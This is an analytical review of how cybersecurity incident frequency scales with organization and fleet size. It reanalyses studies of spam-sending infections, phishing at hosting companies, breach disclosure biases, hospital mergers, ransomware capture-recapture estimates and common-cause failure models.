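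Van Eeten and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the number of spam-sending addresses on the logarithm of the number of subscribers, controlling for market share, connection type and several national characteristics. They interpret the subscriber coefficient of 0.65 as an elasticity, or scaling exponent, so ten times the subscribers would mean about 4.5 times as many spam-sending addresses.

That interpretation is probably wrong, because a note under their results describes the coefficients as standardized. The 0.65 would then mean that infections rise by 0.65 standard deviations when subscribers rise by one standard deviation (both in logarithms). With a single predictor, a standardized coefficient equals the correlation. Subscribers alone explain 43% of the variation in infections, which implies a correlation of √0.43 ≈ 0.66, almost exactly the published coefficient.

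Two other figures in the study allow a rough estimate of the real exponent. One is this 43%, or R² = 0.43. The other is the rank correlation between a provider's subscribers and its infections per subscriber, which is −0.17. This correlation would be zero if infections grew in proportion to subscribers. How far below 1 the exponent must be to produce −0.17 depends on how widely providers scatter around the average line, which R² measures. If both logarithms roughly follow bell curves, and ρ = 0.17 is the size of the correlation, then

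β = 1 / (1 + k·√((1 − R²)/R²)), where k = ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

This gives β ≈ 0.83. Ten times the subscribers would then mean 6.8 times the infections and about a third fewer per subscriber.

The study also splits the providers at 395,000 subscribers and reports a coefficient of 0.56 for the smaller ones and 0.43 for the larger ones. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that infections rise less steeply among large providers. But each half covers a narrower range of sizes than the whole sample, which alone lowers a standardized coefficient, even if the exponent is the same at all sizes. Both values are below 0.65, which is consistent with this effect.

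Van Eeten and colleagues' conclusion that large providers have slightly fewer infections per subscriber is better supported, because all three of their statistical methods give results in the same direction. It contradicts an earlier argument that the largest providers can get away with carelessness because nobody else can risk cutting them off. The researchers suggest that large providers may have to automate their response to infections because of their size.

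The trend with size is clear, but the exponent describes only an average, and providers of similar size commonly differ a hundredfold in infections. The addresses are also an imperfect count of machines, because several machines can share an address, one machine can have many addresses over the years, and some providers block the channel that spam normally uses. The results held when the researchers used daily averages or spam volume instead, which makes a large error from changing addresses less likely.

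The infected machines in this study belong to the providers' customers, so even an accurate count would not show how often anyone broke into the providers' own systems.

### Compromised websites at hosting companies

Web-hosting companies rent out server space for their customers' websites. Criminals often break into these sites and use them for phishing, so the number of phishing sites at each company measures how many of its customers have been compromised. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) matched a year of phishing reports, covering 131,018 domain names, to 45,358 hosting companies. Most of the companies had no reports, and the study includes them, so its sample isn't limited to victims.

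The Poisson regression adds several measures of size one at a time. The last column of the table shows the exponent when all the size measures in the model grow tenfold together.

| Measures in the model | Variation explained | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses assigned to the company | 22% | 0.52 |
| Adding IP addresses that host websites | 65% | 0.85 |
| Adding hosted domains | 83% | 0.90 |
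| Adding the percentage of domains on shared addresses | 84% | 0.89 |

(The percentage in the last row describes the type of business, so the calculation holds it constant.)

The study uses base-10 logarithms for size but natural logarithms for expected counts, so each coefficient has to be divided by ln 10 = 2.303 to get the exponent. In the first model, the coefficient is 1.186, which gives an exponent of 1.186/2.303 = 0.52. Ten times the addresses therefore means e^1.186 = 3.3 times the phishing domains. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues compare the 1.186 with 1, which they describe as the value for proportional growth, but in their units that value is 2.303. A reader who relied on their comparison would think that phishing grows faster than the number of addresses, when it grows much more slowly.

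The exponent rises from 0.52 to about 0.9 because assigned addresses are a poor measure of how much hosting a company does. Companies with a huge number of addresses are mostly broadband providers that host websites as a sideline. Across all the companies, the base-10 logarithm of assigned addresses has a standard deviation of 1.2, compared with 0.9 for hosted domains. A line fitted to predict the logarithm of domains from that of addresses therefore can't have a slope above 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, so a company with ten times the addresses typically has at most 10^0.75 = 5.6 times the domains. The exponent of 0.52 correctly describes how phishing grows with assigned addresses, but it is a poor predictor of how much phishing grows when a company hosts ten times as many websites.

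For the same reason, if companies with ten times the revenue typically have fewer than ten times the machines, an exponent based on revenue will tend to be lower than one based on machines.

The counts vary about 13 times as much as a Poisson model assumes, so the study's very small standard errors understate the uncertainty. But a second list of phishing reports, from a different company, gives an exponent of 0.91 with the same measures, so the result doesn't depend on one list.

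### Phishing and malicious downloads on shared servers

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, looked more closely at shared hosting, in which many customers' websites run on the same server. They counted compromised websites at 1,259 hosting companies in the second half of 2016 and found 49,065 domains with phishing pages and 97,872 that spread malicious software. The median company hosted about 10,000 domains and the largest 33 million.

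Their model is similar and measures size by both the number of domains on shared servers and the number of addresses those servers use. If both grow tenfold, the coefficients imply exponents of 0.94 for phishing and 0.89 for malicious software. The margins of error are about ±0.1, so neither exponent is clearly different from 1. Size alone explains 71% of the variation in phishing and 71% in malicious software.

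This study also partly separates the effect of size from that of security. The researchers scanned 442,684 websites and combined 15 signs of good practice, such as up-to-date software and protected cookies, into four measures of security effort. Adding these measures to the model raises the phishing exponent from 0.94 to 1.07 and leaves the malicious software exponent nearly unchanged, at 0.87. The phishing exponent may rise because larger companies keep their customers' software in better condition, which would hide part of the effect of size when the model leaves out security. However, the increase is not much larger than the margin of error.

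Effort matters at any given size. The model predicts more than 4 times as much phishing for the tenth of companies that maintain their web applications worst as for the tenth that maintain them best. But the median company would only have to grow to about five times its current size to see the same predicted increase.

Hosting comes close to the case of identical, independent offices, in which incidents grow linearly. Each website usually has its own owner, who chooses passwords and software, and a mistake on one site doesn't normally expose the rest. But according to an industry report that the study cites, some attackers take over a shared server and put phishing pages on every website it hosts. Such an attack is one intrusion but could add hundreds of domains to the count. If these attacks are more common at companies that put more websites on each server, separate intrusions may grow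 more slowly than the exponents of about 0.9 suggest.

### Dividing by size in advance

Some studies of infected machines can't yield an exponent because they adjust for size before any analysis. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used data from BitSight, a company that rates organizations' security from outside. They tracked 120 botnets during 2015 and matched infected addresses to 36,982 organizations, including the Fortune 500. They divided each organization's infections by its number of employees.

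Dividing infections by the number of employees is fair only if infections grow in proportion to staff. If the true exponent is below 1, large organizations look safer than small ones even when their security is typical for their size. Edwards and colleagues would have preferred to divide by the number of computers but knew of no straightforward way to count them. They informally tried dividing by the number of IP addresses and got similar results. At some universities and telecommunications companies, they found more infections than employees because students and customers also use the network.

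The study's slope of 0.879 on logarithmic axes relates botnet infections per employee to file sharing per employee. A reader could easily mistake it for a scaling exponent, but it does not measure how infections grow with organization size.

Edwards and colleagues saw no infections at 67% of the organizations, whereas Kotzias and colleagues found malicious or unwanted software at more than 90%. The studies differ in their samples, periods and definitions, and also in where they measured infections. Kotzias and colleagues used data from Symantec's software, which runs on the computers themselves. Edwards and colleagues observed from outside, so they could see only infections that communicate over the internet and couldn't tell how many machines shared an address. If large organizations put more computers behind each address, outside counts will miss more of their infections and the estimated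 exponent will be too low.

Kotzias and colleagues checked how well the two views agree by comparing their records with public blacklists of malicious addresses. Only one industry was in the top ten on both lists, and two of the ten worst industries by infected computers were among the ten best by blacklisted addresses. Part of the mismatch arises because they ranked industries by the percentage of computers infected on one list and by the total number of blacklisted addresses on the other. Ranking by the total favors industries with few addresses.

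### Comparing the exponents

The best estimates of the exponent for compromised machines and websites run from 0.83 to 0.94, which is close to linear. Estimates from public breach records, which count incidents, run from about 0.5 to 0.85. The two sets of results are consistent if the number of machines grows in proportion to revenue and incidents at larger organizations involve more machines. For example, if the exponent is 0.9 for infected machines and 0.6 for incidents, the number of machines per incident would have to grow as n^0.3, or double with each tenfold increase in size. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured both outcomes at the same organizations, and differences in what the sources count as an incident could also explain the gap.

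None of the five studies measures how the chance of a serious breach changes with the number of machines. They also don't count physical sites, such as bank branches or hospitals, so they provide no exponent for sites. The exponents in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Study | Unit counted | Outcome | Exponent or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues | Windows computers | Malicious or unwanted software on at least one computer | Above 0.5 among small organizations (rough) |
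| Van Eeten and colleagues | Subscribers of internet providers | Addresses sending spam | About 0.83 |
| *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* | Assigned IP addresses only | Phishing domains | 0.52 |
| *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* | Assigned addresses, hosting addresses and domains | Phishing domains | 0.89 |
| *Herding Vulnerable Cats* | Domains and addresses on shared servers | Phishing domains | 0.94 |
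| *Herding Vulnerable Cats* | Domains and addresses on shared servers | Domains spreading malicious software | 0.89 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Employees | Botnet infections | None (the method assumes 1) |

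## Separating the effect of size from detection, disclosure and targeting

Most breach statistics count only incidents that someone noticed and reported to a regulator, an interviewer or an insurer. An exponent estimated from them therefore reflects both how often attackers break into firms of different sizes and how often those break-ins are noticed and reported.

### The exponent as a sum

An incident enters the record if someone attempts an attack, the attack succeeds, the firm detects it, and the firm or someone else discloses it. So

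recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

where each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. If each factor varies as a power of firm size, the exponents add:

β(recorded) = β(attempts) + β(success) + β(detection) + β(disclosure)

The next table works through an invented example.

| Factor | Exponent | Firm with 100 staff | Firm with 10,000 staff |
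|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of success | −0.2 | 1% | 0.4% |
| **Actual compromises per year** | **0.3** | **0.10** | **0.40** |
| Chance of detection | 0.2 | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of disclosure | 0.1 | 50% | 79% |
| **Recorded incidents per year** | **0.6** | **0.015** | **0.24** |

The larger firm has 16 times as many recorded incidents but only 4 times as many compromises.

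The bias can also make the recorded exponent too low. Suppose large firms have better lawyers, who find more reasons not to disclose, so that the disclosure exponent is −0.3 instead of 0.1. The recorded exponent is then 0.2, below the true 0.3.

In Biancotti's Italian survey, larger firms seem to have noticed more of their attacks but been less willing to disclose them. The corrections for undetected and undisclosed attacks imply exponents of 0.06 for detection and −0.11 for disclosure, which together lower the corrected exponent of 0.17 to the reported 0.12.

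Differences in detection and disclosure can't explain an arbitrarily steep gradient, because neither probability can exceed 100%. An exponent of 0.5 in public breach records means that, over a thousandfold range of revenue, the largest firms have 32 times as many recorded incidents as the smallest. If reporting alone produced this difference, at most about 3% of compromises at the smallest firms would reach the record. If the true exponent were 0.3, reporting rates would only have to differ by a factor of 4 to produce the recorded 0.5. A factor of 4 is easy to believe, while a factor of 32 is plausible for minor incidents but much less so for serious ones.

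### Targeting and economies of scale in defense

Nobody has a complete count of attempted attacks, so the evidence on the first two factors is mostly indirect. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, published in September 2025 by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses scores that the ratings company CyberCube gives to thousands of firms. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in all eight sectors and is especially high in finance. Very small firms score fairly well on security, firms with $1 million to $10 million in revenue score worst, and the largest firms score best.

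If the scores are right, attempts increase with size, while the chance that an attempt succeeds peaks at a few million dollars in revenue and then falls. Breach frequency should therefore climb steeply among small firms and more slowly among large ones. In Cyentia's data, breach frequency does flatten toward the top revenue tiers, but Wheatley and colleagues found the opposite among listed companies.

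These are model scores, though, and CyberCube may have built in the assumption that attackers prefer large firms. The scores also can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent, because a firm with twice the exposure score doesn't necessarily face twice as many attacks. The security score includes how likely a firm is to attract an attack, so it doesn't measure defense alone. The Office of Financial Research suggests that the smallest firms look well protected mostly because they have little worth stealing.

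A large organization can have better defenses because it spreads the cost of a security team over more computers. The American Hospital Association, a trade group for hospitals, uses this argument in favor of mergers in *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure* (2019). It cites an investigation by ProPublica and a German broadcaster that reported that large health systems protected medical images better. The association has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

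A simple model shows when scale should help. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, consider a firm that loses C if someone hacks it and must spend A/p to keep the probability of that at p. Its total expected cost is pC + A/p, which is lowest at

p* = √(A/C)

Kamiya and colleagues apply this to a single firm, but it also extends easily to firms of different sizes. If A grows as s^u and C as s^v, then p* grows as s^((u−v)/2). Suppose the loss, C, grows as s^0.8, roughly as average insured losses do in NetDiligence's claims. If A didn't depend on size, the chance of being hacked, p*, would fall as s^(−0.4). The best level of spending, √(AC), would grow only as s^0.4, so a larger firm would be safer while spending less per employee.

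However, recorded breaches become more frequent with size. For p* to grow as s^0.5, A would have to grow as s^1.8, so holding a firm ten times larger to the same risk would cost 63 times as much. Some increase makes sense, because a larger firm faces more attackers and has more systems to defend, but a factor of 63 seems too high. Perhaps large firms spend less on security than is optimal in the model, or perhaps part of the 0.5 exponent comes from detection and disclosure.

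### Intrusions that go unnoticed

Data on how long intruders go unnoticed are scarce, and the available figures don't show whether large firms find them sooner. Kamiya and colleagues searched news reports, regulators' files and security blogs for attacks on listed US companies. For the 40 attacks with known dates of intrusion and discovery, the median delay was 14.5 days, the mean was 47 days and the longest was 416 days. Kamiya and colleagues did not break these delays down by firm size. Their sample also excludes intrusions that nobody discovered.

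Slow discovery biases the exponent only if the data end before the intrusion is discovered. Suppose discovery takes an average of two years at small firms and three months at firms 100 times larger, with exponentially distributed times. One year after the intrusions occurred, a researcher would count 39% of those at the small firms and 98% of those at the large ones. This adds ln(98/39) / ln 100 = 0.20 to the exponent. After ten years, the count would include over 99% of both, and the bias would be negligible.

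Reporting delays also make the exponent for the latest years too high if small firms report more slowly than large ones. The estimate will then fall as late reports arrive. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research on thousands of notifications to US state attorneys general, which found that the time from attack to report lengthened significantly after 2017. A researcher with several releases of the same database can check for this bias by recalculating the exponent for one past year from each release.

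Intrusions that remain undiscovered are a bigger problem. In the Spanish figures, 34% of small firms and 82% of large ones have a monitoring system, which gives a rough idea of how much undiscovered intrusions could matter. If typical small and large firms have 22 and 600 staff, and firms discover intrusions only through monitoring, the detection exponent is ln(82/34) / ln(600/22) = 0.27. It should be lower for attacks that victims notice without monitoring, such as ransomware. It could also be lower for skilled intruders, who have more places to hide in a large network even if the firm monitors it.

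### Which breaches firms have to disclose

Disclosure rules often have a threshold, and its effect depends on whether it rises with the size of the firm. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes reported healthcare breaches that affect at least 500 people, so a clinic with 400 patients can lose all their records without appearing on the list. Under Securities and Exchange Commission guidance, listed companies should instead disclose "materially important" incidents. A $5 million loss may be material to a company with $100 million in revenue and trivial to one with $100 billion.

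A disclosure threshold works like an insurance deductible, so the same formula applies. If breach sizes grow as s^γ, the threshold grows as s^δ, and α again measures how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases, then

β(disclosure) = α(γ − δ)

If α = 0.4 and γ = 0.66, the exponent that Wheatley and colleagues found for the size of large breaches, then a fixed threshold (δ = 0) adds 0.26 to the recorded exponent and a threshold proportional to firm size (δ = 1) subtracts 0.14. Two databases of the same breaches could therefore give exponents that differ by 0.4 because one uses health regulators' lists and the other uses securities filings.

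Breach counts also depend on who receives the reports. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must notify the data protection authority of a breach, but must inform the affected people only if the breach threatens their rights and freedoms (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*). The authority's count can therefore be much larger than the number of breaches the public hears about.

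Changes in disclosure law can sharply increase the number of reported breaches. According to the IAPP (2019), an association of privacy professionals, the Dutch data protection authority received 20,881 breach notifications in 2018, of which 15,000 came after the GDPR took effect on May 25. That is about 68 a day, up from 41 a day before. The Netherlands had already had a similar notification duty since 2016, so the increase probably came largely from greater awareness and fear of fines. Actual breaches may also have increased during the year, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. The figures also aren't broken down by organization size, so we can't tell from them whether disclosure biases the size exponent upward or downward.

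IAPP points out that many multinationals have their headquarters in the Netherlands and may report breaches there that happened abroad. Such reports make large organizations appear to be breached more often. Cyentia Institute suspects a similar effect in its own data. Holding companies have unusually many incidents there, probably because the database assigns their subsidiaries' incidents to them.

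US states adopted breach notification laws at different times. California's took effect in 2003, 46 states had one by 2009, and Alabama and South Dakota followed in 2018. A researcher could treat this as a natural experiment and compare large and small firms before and after each law, but sorting firms by the state of their headquarters would misclassify most of the large ones. Kamiya and colleagues note that the duty to disclose depends on where the affected people live. A national retailer therefore had to disclose breaches as soon as the first few states had laws, while a local shop was exempt until its own state had one.

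This difference should have raised the disclosure exponent in the early years and lowered it again as the remaining states passed their own laws. But almost every state had a law by 2009, so the spread of these laws can't explain much of the later fall in Cyentia's exponent from 0.84 to 0.52.

Broader disclosure duties may still have contributed to that fall by adding smaller incidents to the data. In Cyentia's data, the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse dropped from $150,200 in 2008 to $6,900 in 2024, while the median ransomware loss grew twentyfold. Cyentia suggests that new regulations require firms to disclose even minor data losses. If many of the newly disclosed incidents are at small firms, the recorded exponent falls even though the attacks have not changed.

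### Comparing firms that are alike in other ways

A regression can adjust for some of the differences between large and small firms. Kamiya and colleagues studied hacking and malware attacks in which US listed companies lost personal information between 2005 and 2017. They restricted the study to personal information because state laws require firms to disclose its loss. They found 307 attacks at 224 companies. In an average year, 0.47% of companies had at least one attack. The median company that suffered an attack had $10.3 billion in assets, compared with $0.8 billion for the others.

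Kamiya and colleagues use a probit model, in which the chance of an attack is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is a weighted sum of the firm's characteristics. They report b, the weight on the logarithm of total assets, but no exponents. The last column of the table therefore converts b to an exponent with the formula b·φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the normal density. The ratio φ/Φ is 2.91 at an attack rate of 0.47%.

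| Controls, besides the firm's finances and age | b | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed industry | 0.203 | 0.59 |
| Detailed industry and whether the board has a risk committee | 0.241 | 0.70 |
| Competition and growth prospects in the industry | 0.165 | 0.48 |
| Broad sector | 0.190 | 0.55 |

The exponents are close to the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found without controls. This suggests that differences between industries aren't the main reason for the effect of size. With other characteristics held constant, finance companies were no more likely to suffer an attack than manufacturers.

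The full effect of size is larger than these exponents indicate, because some of the controls also measure size. At the average attack rate, a Fortune 500 company is about 2.5 times as likely to be attacked as another company with the same assets. Kamiya and colleagues interpret membership as a sign of visibility, which would make the difference an effect of targeting. But journalists and regulators also watch famous companies more closely, so the difference could equally be an effect of disclosure.

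The model has no direct measure of security spending, the number of computers or the amount of personal data. The share of assets that are intangible, such as software and brands, is only a loose proxy for the amount of data. The closest measure of defensive effort is whether a company has a board risk committee. Companies with one were about 70% less likely to suffer an attack, but that could reflect generally cautious management, since a committee doesn't stop intruders by itself.

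How the study counts attacks also affects the exponent. The study assigns the 144 of 307 attacks that hit subsidiaries to their parent companies, which raises the exponent if large companies own more subsidiaries. It also counts several attacks in one year as a single attack, which lowers the exponent because repeat attacks are more common at large companies.

Kamiya and colleagues checked their database against news reports for 2012. The database included 17 of the 18 incidents they found, and the other involved no personal information. This suggests that the database covers publicized attacks well, but the check can't detect attacks that companies kept quiet.

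### Hospitals before and after mergers

A merger changes an organization's size quickly, so comparing the same hospitals before and after one might isolate the effect of size. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched US hospital mergers with breach reports to the Department of Health and Human Services from 2010 to 2022. For each deal, Clement looked for breaches that the buyer, seller or target reported within a year before or after closing. Clement compared these hospitals with others whose own mergers would close at least two years later, because hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do.

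| Type of breach | Comparison group | Merging hospitals | Estimated effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.2% | 6.1% | 4.2 |
| Misconduct or carelessness by insiders | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Hacking | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.6 |
| Hacking, year before closing | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| Hacking, year after closing | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6 |

The estimated effects differ from the simple gaps between the columns because the regression adjusts for persistent differences between hospitals. The margin of error on the overall effect is about 3 percentage points either way.

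Breaches roughly doubled around hospital mergers, but larger size can't be the whole reason. More than half of the increase in hacking came before the deal closed, when the hospitals still had separate computer systems. Clement argues that news of a merger attracts more attacks, partly because a hospital that can afford to buy another can presumably afford a ransom. After closing, combining incompatible systems creates new weaknesses that make attacks more likely to succeed. Both effects come from the merger process and may fade once it is over.

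The finding is therefore compatible with economies of scale. If two equal hospitals each have λ breaches a year and the exponent is 0.5, the merged hospital should eventually have 2^0.5·λ ≈ 1.4λ breaches a year, compared with 2λ for the two separately. That would be about 30% fewer breaches after a dangerous transition. Testing this would require following merged hospitals for years after they finish combining their systems.

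Mergers can also affect detection and disclosure. Buyers inspect a target's computer systems before closing and may find old intrusions, and lawyers may insist on reporting them. Clement gives three arguments against this explanation for the increase in hacking reports before closing. Ransomware, which is hard to conceal, accounts for over a third of the increase. Reports of insider misconduct fell before closing in recent years, though a push to disclose should have raised them too. And reports neither jumped just before closing nor dropped right after. But Clement acknowledges that hospitals may delay some reports on purpose.

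Clement could not directly test whether the two groups would have followed the same trend without the mergers, and a hospital's finances could affect both its security and the timing of its merger. The results for 2018 to 2022 are also inconsistent. In one table, almost the entire increase in hacking occurs in the year after the merger closed, but another table lists the same numbers for the year before.

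Clement also looked at 76 deals in which the buyer was an investor with no hospital systems to combine. All seven breaches in these deals involved insiders, and none involved hacking. The absence of hacking fits the idea that combining systems is dangerous, but it could easily be chance, because the 2.6% hacking rate for merging hospitals in general would produce only about two cases in 76 deals.

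### Incidents that are hard to hide

The most direct check for reporting bias is to estimate the exponent again for incidents that victims can't easily miss or conceal. A company doesn't need a monitoring system to notice ransomware that shuts down its computers. If breach frequency rose with size mainly because larger organizations detect more of their breaches, the rise should be much weaker for ransomware than for other incidents.

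In the UK survey, the frequency of ransomware rises more steeply with organization size than the frequency of all breaches and attacks together. The ransomware figures are rough, but they show no sign that the increase with size disappears when attacks are easy to detect.

Even ransomware attacks can stay out of official breach records. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* quotes the country's privacy regulator as saying that some organizations decided not to report ransomware attacks because they had no evidence that anyone had accessed or copied data. Victims can easily tell that a server has been encrypted, but they still partly decide whether the attack counts as a breach.

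Lists of victims published by attackers don't depend on victims disclosing the breach. Many ransomware groups threaten to post stolen data on a public leak page if the victim doesn't pay. A researcher can count the victims of each size on these pages and divide by the number of companies of that size. If the exponent relating breach frequency to company size is 0.4 on leak pages and 0.6 in official notifications for the same country and years, about 0.2 of the official figure probably comes from disclosure. The comparison is only valid if large and small victims are about equally likely to pay, because companies that pay quickly may never appear on a leak page.

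Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, combined leak pages with police reports and the records of companies that help victims recover. They used capture-recapture, a method that estimates how many cases are missing from every list by looking at how much the lists overlap. With two independent lists of n₁ and n₂ cases, of which m appear on both, the estimated total is

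N = n₁·n₂ / m

The overlap also gives the reporting rate for each size of company, which is the disclosure factor in the decomposition. In an invented example, the police know of 40 attacks on large companies, recovery firms know of 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100, so the police know of 40% of them. For small companies, the numbers are 30, 60 and 6. The estimated total is then 300, and the police know of 10%. The police have more cases from large companies even though small ones suffered three times as many attacks. If the large companies are 100 times the size of the small ones, the disclosure exponent is ln 4 / ln 100 = 0.30.

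A preprint of *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) estimates that large Dutch companies suffered 138 ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2022, or about 35 a year. This method calculates the total from the overlap between lists of known attacks, and its main risk is that the lists aren't independent. If recovery firms encourage their clients to call the police, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. A third list helps because researchers can then test whether cases on one list are unusually likely to be on another.

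Insurance claims offer a weaker check on the effect of disclosure, since policyholders who don't report an incident forgo a payout. Claim frequency grows with organization size with an exponent of 0.34 to 0.46 in Coalition's claims for 2025, compared with 0.52 for incidents in Cyentia's latest public records. The gap could arise because larger organizations disclose a greater share of their incidents, if that share grows with size with an exponent of around 0.1. The different mix of incidents in the two datasets could also explain it, and lawsuits may push the claims exponent up.

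These checks work best for extortion, where the attacker wants the victim to know. A thief who copies files and leaves makes no demand and posts nothing, so the company may never find out. For such thefts, the detection factor could be small at firms of every size, and how it changes with size cannot be measured from ransomware or leak pages.

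## Moving from firms of different sizes to one growing fleet

The exponents in the previous sections come from comparing different organizations, but the operator of a fleet wants to know how its own incident rate will change as it adds machines. An exponent of 0.6 across firms doesn't mean a firm that grows tenfold will have four times as many incidents.

### Comparing cities and watching one grow

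Research on cities has tested this inference directly. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, examined the built-up area of 19 cities. Within each city, area grew roughly in proportion to population (an exponent of about 1), but across the cities at any one date, the exponent was only 0.5 to 0.7. Applying the cross-city exponent to one of these cities as it grew would have wrongly predicted that it became steadily denser.

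Their algebra also applies to firms. Let x be the logarithm of a firm's number of machines, and suppose that each firm's incident rate follows its own line, ln λ = α + b·x. Here b is the exponent for that firm's growth, and α is the firm's general level of risk. A line fitted across firms then has the slope

β = b̄ + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (b − b̄)·x)/Var(x)

where b̄ is the average of b. The slope across firms equals the average exponent for growth only if the two covariance terms are zero or cancel out. If every firm has the same b, the last term disappears, but the middle one remains whenever large firms are better or worse protected than small ones.

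In an invented example, a firm with 1,000 machines has 0.1 incidents a year and a firm with 100,000 machines has 1.6, so the exponent across the two is 0.6. Suppose incidents at each firm grow in proportion to its number of machines, and the larger firm protects each machine about six times better. If the smaller firm grows to 100,000 machines without improving its security, it will have 10 incidents a year rather than the larger firm's 1.6.

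The two exponents can also differ because conditions other than size change over time. Marquis and Barthelemy estimated an exponent of about 1.13 for total wages across 363 US metropolitan areas, but the average exponent within individual areas from 1969 to 2015 was between 4 and 5. Wages probably rose for many reasons unrelated to population, including inflation. Similarly, if a fleet grows tenfold while attackers independently become twice as active, breaches that are proportional to fleet size will appear to grow with an exponent of ln 20 / ln 10 ≈ 1.3.

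Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) also found that growing cities usually depart from the line fitted across cities. But in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (2019), Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues studied 5,507 Brazilian municipalities and found that individual exponents differed but their average was close to the exponent across municipalities. This held once the researchers removed external influences and kept only places that had grown enough. If firms behave like these municipalities, an exponent from breach records could describe the average growing firm fairly well but be badly wrong for a particular one.

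### When a comparison of firms can predict growth

The exponent across firms applies to one growing fleet only if the new machines resemble those a larger firm would have. A firm with ten times the computers usually also has more offices, mailboxes and kinds of equipment. An operator that adds a thousand identical servers adds almost none of these, so its email fraud, which makes up much of the insurance claims data, should hardly increase. The new machines can also be riskier than the old ones, for example if the operator rents them in a data center where another company's staff have physical access.

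The exponent across firms applies to one growing fleet only if the operator's staff and controls change with size as they do across firms. That exponent includes whatever protection large firms get from their bigger security teams. An operator that grows tenfold in two years with the same team doesn't get that benefit, while one that already has a large firm's defenses can add machines without its protection deteriorating.

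Applying results from firms of different sizes to one growing fleet also requires that the attackers be the same. In *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) distinguish opportunistic attackers, who try a standard method on many victims and don't care which ones it works on, from targeted attackers, who adapt their methods to one chosen victim. Opportunistic attacks plausibly grow with the number of exposed machines. Targeted attackers choose a victim for the value of what it holds, which may be the same on 100 machines as on 10,000. Böhme and colleagues consider probabilities less suitable for targeted attacks and recommend worst-case analysis or game theory instead. A firm can attract more targeted attackers if it becomes famous as it grows, but adding servers doesn't by itself make it more famous.

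### A fixed part and a part that grows

The simplest model of a growing fleet has two sources of incidents:

λ(n) = c + p·n

Here n is the number of machines, and p is the rate at which attackers compromise any one machine through a weakness of its own, such as a configuration mistake. The constant c is the rate of common-cause compromise, in which a single failure, such as a stolen administrator credential, exposes the whole fleet.

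Suppose c = 0.01 and p = 0.00001 per year. At 100 machines, common causes produce ten of every eleven incidents. The two parts are equal at n = c/p = 1,000 machines, and beyond that the growing part takes over. The exponent at any size is the share of incidents that come from single machines:

β(n) = p·n / (c + p·n)

The exponent rises from 0.09 at 100 machines to 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.91 at 10,000, so no single exponent describes the fleet. An analyst with data from only 100 and 10,000 machines would still fit an exponent of 0.5, because the breach rate rises 10 times, from 0.011 to 0.11, for 100 times the machines.

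Extrapolating that exponent to a million machines gives 0.11 × 100^0.5 = 1.1 incidents a year, about a ninth of the model's value of about 10. The fitted exponent would have looked like evidence of economies of scale in security, although each additional machine is exactly as risky as the last.

### Common causes in reliability engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long used the same split between shared and separate failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Servers that run the same software under the same administrators fit this description.

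In the beta-factor model, one of the methods in the NRC's risk assessment handbook, a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group. This fraction is written f here, because β already stands for the scaling exponent. If each component fails at a total rate q, the rate of separate failure events in a group of n is

f·q + n·(1 − f)·q

This is the fixed-plus-linear model, with c = f·q and p = (1 − f)·q. In the example above, q is 0.01001 and f is 99.9%, so almost all the risk to any one machine comes from common causes. Yet in a fleet of a million machines, 99.9% of the incidents start with a weakness on a single machine. An operator who knew only f might wrongly conclude that the number of machines hardly matters.

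Common causes have a different effect on a safety system, which fails only when all its backups fail. Suppose each pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and a tenth of that chance comes from a cause that disables all the pumps at once. Two pumps both fail about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent, and adding a third pump lowers this only to 0.10%. Theft can require only one compromised machine, so the independent failures that backups guard against well are the ones that accumulate as the fleet grows.

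Insurance research shows the same contrast. Böhme and colleagues simulate 200 insured risks, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. A shared event, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, determines part of each risk's chance of loss. The expected total loss is $40 million however large that part is. But when the shared part reaches 30%, the insurer could realistically lose $100 million in one period.

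Correlation between machines makes extreme years worse for the insurer, but the same number of compromised machines then comes from fewer separate incidents. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and the machines are independent, at least one compromise a year is almost certain. If all the risk is shared, attackers compromise all 1,000 machines together in one year out of 100.

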